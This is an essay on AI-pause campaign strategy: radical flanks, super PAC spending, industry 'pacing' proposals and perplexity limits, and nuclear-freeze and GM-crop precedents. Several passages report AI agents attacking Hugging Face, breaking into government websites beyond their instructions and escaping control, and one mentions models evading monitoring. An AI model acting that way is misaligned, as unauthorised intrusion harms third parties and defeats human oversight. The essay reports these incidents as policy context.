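As a coalition grows, its leaders lose control over what people do in its name. A movement's most extreme members can help its moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Researchers call this the radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement, a moderate group and a second group whose tactics and aims were either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

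In these experiments, people took more notice of what activists did than of how much they asked for. That weakens the argument for demanding a worldwide shutdown to make a testing law look modest. It doesn't refute the argument, because the experiments weren't about AI and a demand might still change what politicians are willing to discuss.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. The study had no control group, so other news could have contributed. Rogers, who co-wrote the paper, gives another example in her interview with Transformer.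 Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, on which more moderate groups then made progress.

Violence seems to lose movements more support outside the laboratory. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates won about 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the vote in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He found that the violence probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, as news coverage shifted from civil rights to public order.

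The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house was the act of one man rather than a protest. According to Transformer, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found him carrying a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written online about existential risk. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, but they reportedly had no connection with him.

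PauseAI, which already barred its members from any illegal activity, condemned the firebombing. This was morally right, and the research suggests it was also tactically sensible, because moderates benefit from a contrast with extremists only if the public can tell the two apart. The suspect's messages on PauseAI's chat server made that distinction harder to see, and some readers may have first heard of the organisation through coverage of the attack.

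Nobody appears to have measured how the attack affected support for PauseAI or for AI regulation. Public concern at least didn't collapse in polls, where about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February. But the two polls came from different organisations, and the summer's incidents with AI agents may have hidden a drop caused by the attack. Transformer found that the attack delighted many people online. Their approval wouldn't help a campaign that needs votes from both parties, and it might encourage another attack.

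Peaceful lawbreaking fits the research better. Common Dreams reports that more than 30 student activists, some from the Sunrise Movement, occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested 13 of them. If the British findings apply, a sit-in like this could make a group that only writes letters look more moderate. A polling company could check by asking the same people about both groups before and after the next sit-in.

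### The coalition on the other side

The students' placards at that sit-in included "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Leading the Future, the main political network on the industry's side, is made up of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million, over half of the total it claimed.

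Like a group of churches and unions, this coalition can unite around what its members oppose. A venture capital firm, a search company and the president of a frontier developer compete for money and customers, and might disagree about which federal rules they want, but they can still agree to oppose candidates who would regulate them heavily. A few companies can also make large donations more easily than hundreds of organisations can persuade their members to donate.

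The groups opposing Leading the Future started later and with less money. In June 2026, Blavity reported that Guardrails Alliance had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least another $15 million within months. Leading the Future then had at least twenty times what Guardrails Alliance had raised. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. You Can Push Back and Public First also supported him. Public First is a useful model for a coalition that wants to avoid being tied to one party, since former Republican congressman Chris Stewart and former Democratic congressman Brad Carson launched it together.

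Some of the money goes toward persuading voters about AI itself. Hardin reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on its *Protect What's Human* advertisements, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. These advertisements could make voters care more about AI. But a super PAC can attack a candidate on any subject, so a network that wants to punish a supporter of AI regulation may do best by talking about crime or taxes.

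The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 settled who will vote on AI laws in the Congress that starts work in January 2027. They don't show whether voters support AI regulation, because people chose candidates for many reasons and could not vote on AI separately. A super PAC's record of wins and losses is also weak evidence of its influence. Suppose it supports 50 candidates, of whom 40 are certain to win and ten have an even chance. About 45 will win even if its support has no effect, and it can then advertise a success rate of 90 percent.

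A better test would compare candidates in similar districts who did and didn't face heavy spending from Leading the Future, and adjust for how each party did nationally. Researchers would also have to look at what legislators do afterwards, because the spending could affect policy without changing who wins. An incumbent who watches a colleague face millions of dollars in attack advertisements may drop a bill even if the colleague wins.

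### The price of taking a side

A coalition aligned with one party risks losing the other's support. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become partisan in America and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". Polarisation does harm a campaign, but the support a partisan group gains could outweigh that harm. Irreplaceable may reach union members and students whom a bipartisan group would never reach, and some of them may work much harder for the cause than a lukewarm supporter on the other side.

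Whether gaining support from one party is worth losing support from the other depends on the vote a campaign has to win. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster. Suppose each party holds 50 seats, and 45 Democrats and 15 Republicans support an AI bill, exactly the 60 it needs. If a progressive campaign wins over the last five Democrats but makes six Republicans withdraw, the bill has 59 votes and fails. The same campaign might succeed in a state legislature where Democrats hold a large majority, because the bill could pass there without any Republican votes.

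The Declaration was an attempt to limit this drawback. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump voters preferred a future with humans in charge to one with fast, lightly regulated AI. Both majorities are large, and the 16-point gap between them is modest. But the preferred option also promised protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountability for companies, so the result shows that the package is popular, but not what Trump voters think of each part. The institute also had an interest in the result.

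The walkout's organisers accepted a greater risk of losing conservative support. One of their partners was Schools Drop ICE, a campaign against the federal immigration agency. A conservative who wants to stop superintelligence would have had to march beside that campaign, and a Republican senator could cite it to dismiss the whole event. Joining was particularly risky for Humans in Control, which calls itself cross-partisan and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election.

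A survey experiment could measure this risk. Researchers could show people the same demand for a freeze with no sponsor, with the names of Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, or with the names of the Sunrise Movement and Women's March. They could then compare support among Republicans and Democrats and count how many in each group write to their representative. De Simone's worry is exaggerated if the progressive sponsors lose the campaign hardly any Republican supporters, but if they lose it ten for every Democrat who writes, a campaign in Congress should choose other sponsors.

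Conservatives are also organising on their own. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, planned nationwide protests against data centres for 18 July 2026, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). She accused politicians of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires", a charge that protesters at the October walkout could also have used. The month before, she had led a letter from conservative leaders asking for strict vetting of AI.

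Kremer and the Sunrise Movement can support the same restriction on data centres even though they will probably never appear together. Kremer's supporters can lobby Republican senators while Sunrise's lobby Democratic ones, and both groups of senators can vote for the restriction, much as senators from both parties joined in the 99–1 vote that protected state AI laws. AI safety groups could help by giving both networks the same short bill. They would have to accept that neither network would mention extinction, and that both might lose interest once local data centres were under control.

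## Whether the companies that build AI can be won over

If Congress passed a law to slow AI, the companies would have to obey it. Without such a law, they choose their own speed, and campaigners disagree about what could change that. Supporters of a positive vision think the people who build AI must be able to accept the plan, so it has to leave them something worth building, especially if some of them work on AI because they see no hope in anything else. Many supporters of a pause think companies in a race will slow down only if outsiders force them to, and suspect that any plan the companies like is too weak.

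The best test so far came in September 2026, when the heads of three rival companies said within a few days of each other that AI should develop more slowly. No law required them to say so, which suggests that persuasion can work on AI companies. But they spoke after two months of rogue agents, resignations and public alarm, so they seem to have needed pressure as well.

### Before and after 12 September

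OpenAI had already slowed some of its AI training in August. It announced the pause on 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It also moved resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

The pause was fairly narrow. According to 刘's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Some of the work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also seen signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which calls for stricter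 precautions. This was close to a conditional pause, but OpenAI set the condition itself and decided when to continue. Some people online suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and nobody outside the company could easily check.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and employees had left OpenAI too.

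Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, a Saturday. Murphy reported that Altman and Musk had backed it by that afternoon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had taken a similar position earlier. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July employee statement *Pacing the Frontier*, named him in a comment attached to it as one of the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

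Altman had already paused some training and raised the idea of a joint pause before Amodei's essay, so the essay didn't change his mind. But it gave rival executives a specific proposal they could all endorse in public, which is useful when none of them wants to go first.

### How far pacing falls short of a pause

Amodei proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

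In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government help, partly because competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky. The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports how Amodei ranks these possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

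The first step doesn't slow training directly, although a company could hardly prove that it was slowing down without that step. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman's similar view that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A PauseAI supporter would want the most capable training to stop until somebody had shown that it was safe to continue, whereas pacing lets it continue unless somebody finds a reason to hold it back.

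Amodei's position had still changed a lot in three months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, because AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Anthropic said that month that it supported having the option to slow or halt development if safety work fell behind. By September, Amodei thought it was time to use that option. He was still worried about speed, but he now wanted the technology to slow down instead of relying on politicians to catch up.

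### Why they changed their minds

Amodei's stated reasons were AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face attack, in which he thought OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm behaving the same way could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had also had milder incidents.

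An executive's account of his own motives isn't strong evidence, but the timing supports this one, because both of OpenAI's pauses in training followed particular incidents. The company paused some training a month after the July attack. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without permission.

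Public opinion explains the timing less well, because most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The executives may have wanted to calm voters before the midterm elections, which were seven weeks away when Amodei published his essay, but the companies made further proposals on 30 November, after the vote. If public opinion mattered, it was probably because the summer's incidents had made people care more, so the incidents would still be the first cause.

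Fear of harsher law is a more plausible motive for November than for September. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects a strict law has a reason to propose a milder one first. Yet Amodei asked for a federal law that would set minimum rules and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly wanted to avoid strict rules would ask for a federal law that stopped states from going further.

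The companies also had commercial reasons. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects whoever is ahead. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

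Commercial interest explains OpenAI's agreement less easily. It was behind, and 刘 reports that investors were disappointed because its revenue had grown by only 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. But Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Such a company may give up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

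Sincere belief is compatible with all of these. An executive can be frightened by what the models do and also notice that a joint slowdown would suit the company. Observers can tell fear from self-interest by looking at what a company does when its rivals don't have to do the same.

### The people who disagreed

Some critics saw the proposal as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to favour themselves. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it used fear to get rules that hurt start-ups. The charge has some merit against embedded evaluators, since a company with billions in revenue can easily provide desks and laptops for them, while a start-up might struggle. It is weaker against a speed limit that applies only to models that advance the frontier, because that would restrict the leading company most.

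According to ABC News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown and has a more optimistic vision of AI's future. Some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves. Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the employee statement in July, so persuading the people who build AI doesn't necessarily persuade their chief executive.

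Zuckerberg's refusal is also some evidence against the idea that a hopeful vision wins over the people building AI. He and Amodei both expect great benefits from AI, but Amodei concludes that it is worth taking care over, while Zuckerberg concludes that it shouldn't wait for an agreement between rivals. President Trump also rejected a slowdown at first, but the voluntary accord he signed with the companies at the end of September included steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

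### What the companies did next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, which fulfils the company's first promise. Anthropic had agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In September, Altman had called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too.

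Both companies also delayed models. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

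It is a real loss, but a small one compared with the acceleration he is worried about. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a company improved its models at double the old speed but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Delayed releases therefore don't show that development has slowed, especially since a company can keep doing research on models it hasn't released.

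Anthropic's other new measure targets the acceleration itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei hopes this will be a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic's chief executive also thinks that governments should require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter as long. This gap is one of the clearest public measures of how much competition limits a company that says it wants to slow down.

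The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, calculates how much delay the 14-day waits would add in total (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026). If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, the waits would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

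Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He points to a debate about whether AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against doing so, and Vitalik Buterin and Zvi Mowshowitz have criticised his argument. So some people who want a halt still hope to persuade the companies, and are asking them for much more than Amodei offers.

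### An argument about how to measure a limit

The July statement asked for technical tools to pace development, and two of its signatories soon argued over one such tool. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits in November, with perplexity as a shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Training first teaches a model to guess the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*, then over *N* tokens

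loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them. On average, it is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor what their models do well enough. He published OpenAI's figures to start this off, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause would have relied on computing power.

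On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for both building AI and limiting it because AI should empower people and leave them in charge. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

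OpenAI's proposal combines a restriction with a positive vision that is close to what most Americans already want. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, a legislator couldn't yet turn the restriction into law, and a competitor could endorse it without changing anything.

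Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to relying on this one.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's overall capability score GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

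Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. His third and most serious objection is that a company that can't improve the first stage of training will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

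Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, Ivanov found that those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best ones. If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov warns it may not be, progress that would take 12 months without a limit would take about 23 months with one (12 ÷ 0.52), or anywhere from 16 to 34 months given the uncertainty. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies would work harder on everything the limit left out.

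The exchange still went further than the companies had in September, when they agreed only on a direction. Both companies published figures that rivals normally keep secret, and their disagreement was about which numbers to use.

### What this means for campaigners

The episode most strongly supports asking for a slowdown that keeps AI's benefits. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, but he accepted a delay, outside evaluators and a speed limit. Supporters of a positive vision are right that builders will agree to more if the plan lets them keep building. The episode also gives some support to experts who work quietly, because Pachocki and Kaplan are arguing about the sort of detail that a slogan leaves out.

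But danger seems to have started the change. Amodei published his account of AI's benefits in 2024, but he didn't ask for slower development until AI began to speed up its own progress and agents escaped control. His explanation of how good practices spread between companies also relies on pressure. In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. Campaigners for a pause could use the same method by persuading talented researchers to refuse jobs at companies that won't accept a speed limit.

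The companies' conduct also supports the pause campaigners' main claim about competition. Anthropic waits 14 days, although it recommends at least 60, and OpenAI says it needs shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. Voluntary steps are easy to reverse, as Anthropic showed in February. Companies that have been won over still need a law, and most of them now say they do.

The events of one autumn can't show which strategy works better, because the incidents, resignations, public alarm and approaching election all happened at the same time. Nobody can know what Altman would have done if only the Hugging Face attack or only the protests had happened. The evidence also comes from a handful of executives, and Zuckerberg responded differently to the same news.

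Anthropic's next decisions will be better evidence of whether it can be persuaded if it makes them when AI is less in the news. Amodei has said the company will delay training beyond January if he isn't satisfied with its safety work, and that it may lengthen the 14-day wait. If it does either while its rivals carry on, persuasion will have achieved more than the pause campaigners expect. If the wait is still 14 days a year from now, the campaigners will have good reason to spend their time on legislators rather than AI companies.

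## What earlier campaigns to restrict or redirect a technology achieved

Earlier campaigners also had to choose between persuading companies and changing the law. In the early 1980s, Americans demanded a freeze on the nuclear arms race, which was close to demanding a pause. In the late 1990s, Europeans kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of most of their fields and supermarkets. American climate campaigners failed to get a limit on emissions in 2010, then won public investment in clean energy in 2022 through a law that was close to a funded positive vision.

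| Outcome | Nuclear freeze | European GM campaign | US climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | About 72% for, 20% against | 23% viewed GM food positively in 2010 | Majorities for action in both periods |
| Salience | High in 1982–83, lower afterwards | High enough to change what shops sold | Low for most voters |
| Organised action | A rally of up to a million, and wins in nine of ten states | Protests and consumer pressure on retailers | Mostly lobbying |
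| Law | A non-binding House resolution | Labelling rules, a halt to approvals and national bans | No cap in 2010, tax credits in 2022, many of them ended in 2025 |
| Pace or safety | Earlier arms talks, and later cuts whose cause is disputed | Hardly any GM crops in Europe, rapid growth elsewhere | More clean energy, but no limit on emissions |

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups were asking their government to stop making nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Forsberg proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but keep the ones they had. Opponents would find it hard to call that surrender. PauseAI defends its treaty proposal in the same way.

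Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour of the freeze and 20 percent against. Estimates of the crowd at the New York rally on 12 June 1982 range from 750,000 to a million. That autumn, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, and voters approved nine of them. Together with the local ballots, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate. No AI campaign has mobilised public support on nearly this scale.

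But much of the public's support for the freeze depended on it not giving the Soviets an advantage. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* reports a poll in which 72 percent wanted a freeze, but only 30 percent still would if it gave the Soviets an advantage. President Reagan told the public that it would. His staff also looked for ways to divide the coalition. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, quotes officials who saw abortion as a "public relations goldmine" because it might draw Catholic bishops away from the freeze.

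Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In a December 1982 poll for Time, 39 percent agreed that foreign Communists had duped its leaders, and 32 percent thought it was a genuine grassroots movement. A campaign with millions of real supporters can still be accused of astroturfing, as Leicht fears.

Forsberg's allies had planned to build local support for several years before asking Congress to act. But sympathetic members of Congress introduced resolutions early, and the campaign felt it had to go along, according to Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022). The House passed its version on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. By then, the text allowed the United States to go on modernising and deploying weapons until both it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement, according to the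 summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons with new ones of the same type.

The resolution was also non-binding. Reagan's supporters had added an amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless arms cuts followed within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Reagan opposed an immediate freeze but called this amendment "especially welcome" (statement, Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate rejected a similar resolution.

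In 1984 the Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their platform and lost the presidential election badly. Yet a large majority still wanted a freeze in a January 1985 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), so millions of people who supported a freeze had voted for a president who opposed it.

### Whether the freeze moved Reagan

No government adopted the freeze, but Reagan later negotiated large arms cuts with the Soviet Union. Wittner thinks protesters pushed him to do so. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze reached Congress, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

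Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan did not need to be pushed to seek nuclear disarmament. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons since 1945, when he planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally until his film studio stopped him. By 1963 he was arguing that the Soviets could not afford an arms race and would eventually accept deep cuts. In Lettow's account, the weapons build-up and the later cuts were parts of one plan. At a summit in Reykjavík in 1986, Reagan proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed, but the deal collapsed because Reagan would not restrict his missile defence programme.

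Both sides rely on judgements about private motives, and they disagree even about what Shultz thought of abolition. Wittner writes that the idea horrified him, while Lettow calls him the only senior official who sympathised with it. Many of the historians also have a stake in the answer. Cortright, who credits the movement, led a disarmament group at the time, and Lettow gave his account as a lecture at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peterson complains that former activists dominate the history of the freeze. He thinks the movement had lost its strength before the 1984 election and did not influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the treaties came.

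Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had protested as a student, finds in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that pressure from the freeze movement made the administration meet the Soviets earlier than it had intended and hurry to prepare its own proposals. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details. This is compatible with Lettow's evidence, since Reagan's beliefs could explain what he asked for even if the protests affected the timing of the talks.

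*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), a statistical analysis of the Cold War covering more than one president, also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Fear of war can both bring out protesters and give a president reasons to negotiate, and no statistical model can completely separate the effect of protest from the effect of that fear. Still, the finding makes it less likely that the freeze merely coincided with a president who was about to negotiate anyway.

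The talks also needed a willing partner. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Wittner, by contrast, says that Gorbachev listened to Western activists and took their advice on several missile cuts. But American voters had no say in who led the Soviet Union, and they have none in who leads China.

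That rivalry is the main similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. In both cases, an agreement between two governments would cover most of the danger, but each government fears that the other will cheat. The differences mostly make an AI pause harder to win. Everyone in 1982 knew that a nuclear bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. AI agents have broken into computers but have so far caused nothing on that scale. People also hope that more advanced AI will bring benefits such as a cure for cancer, which nobody expected from new missiles, and a nuclear freeze would have let both countries keep the weapons they relied on for deterrence. Missiles take years to build and satellites can count many of them, so negotiators had time that they might not have with AI. AI campaigners have one advantage, which is that inspectors could start with a handful of chip factories.

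### How Europe kept out GM crops

The European campaign against GM crops had much more effect on the law. By 2010, farmers in 29 countries were growing GM crops on 148 million hectares. European farmers grew them on only about 0.1 percent of their farmland, and the EU had approved just two varieties for cultivation, according to *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012).

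Many accounts of European resistance to GM food begin with food scares. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Europeans had therefore just learned to distrust official assurances about food safety when the first American GM soybeans arrived later that year, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones.

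Europeans were already uneasy about genetic engineering before the scare, so it can't be the whole explanation. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, cites a 1995 survey in which 57 percent of Germans and 85 percent of Swedes called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21 percent of Americans. Stephan treats the food scares as catalysts. They seem to have made an existing opinion more salient, much as the summer of 2026 may have done for AI.

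Supermarkets then acted on that opinion. A few large chains sold much of Europe's food, and each could lose customers to the others. After the frozen food retailer Iceland promised to make products without GM soy, Sainsbury's and other British chains removed GM ingredients from their own brands. This was fairly easy because suppliers could keep ordinary soy separate. Protesters could therefore get GM ingredients removed by persuading the shops, without having to persuade Monsanto, the American company that sold most of the GM seeds.

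Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compared similar campaigns against genetically modified food in Britain and the United States. They found that the British campaign effectively closed the market, while the American one had a negligible effect, and they attribute the difference partly to how each country's food industry was organised. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, also identified industry structure as a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe. American food companies were more dispersed and less exposed to pressure from shoppers, and most of the large ones fought mandatory labelling.

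Shoppers also had little to lose by rejecting GM food. The first GM crops saved farmers money or trouble, but the food wasn't noticeably cheaper or tastier. Monsanto spent $1.6 million advertising the benefits in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM products rose from 44 percent before the campaign to 51 percent after it. Hostile newspaper coverage may have caused the rise, but the advertisements clearly didn't overcome it. An AI company that pays to promote a positive vision also risks failing to improve public opinion.

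Finally, EU rules gave opponents many chances to block GM products. Under a 1990 law, any member state could object to an application to market a GM product, and a state could provisionally ban an approved product if it had reason to think it dangerous. A British company applied to sell GM oilseed rape in 1994. The British government recommended approval and a qualified majority of states agreed in February 1995, but disputes over labelling delayed the product until mid-1997. In June 1999, environment ministers backed a moratorium, and new approvals stopped for several years.

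American officials suspected that Europe's restrictions on GM crops were protectionist, but European seed companies also lost sales, and livestock farmers may have paid more for feed. France, which had much to gain from protecting its farmers, was at first one of the strongest supporters of GM crops.

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops survived strong opposition. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU on all the major issues, and the European Commission failed to make countries lift their bans. In 2015 the EU gave its members a clear right to ban the crops' cultivation in their own territory. But *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the campaign's success a rare achievement that depended on peculiar circumstances, and predicts that changes in world farming will make it harder to sustain.

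*From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that protest against biotechnology also changed companies from inside. It weakened the managers who championed the technology and made investment look less certain, so some firms moved investment away from projects in Germany. This is a concern for campaigners who want to stop research, because the work may continue elsewhere.

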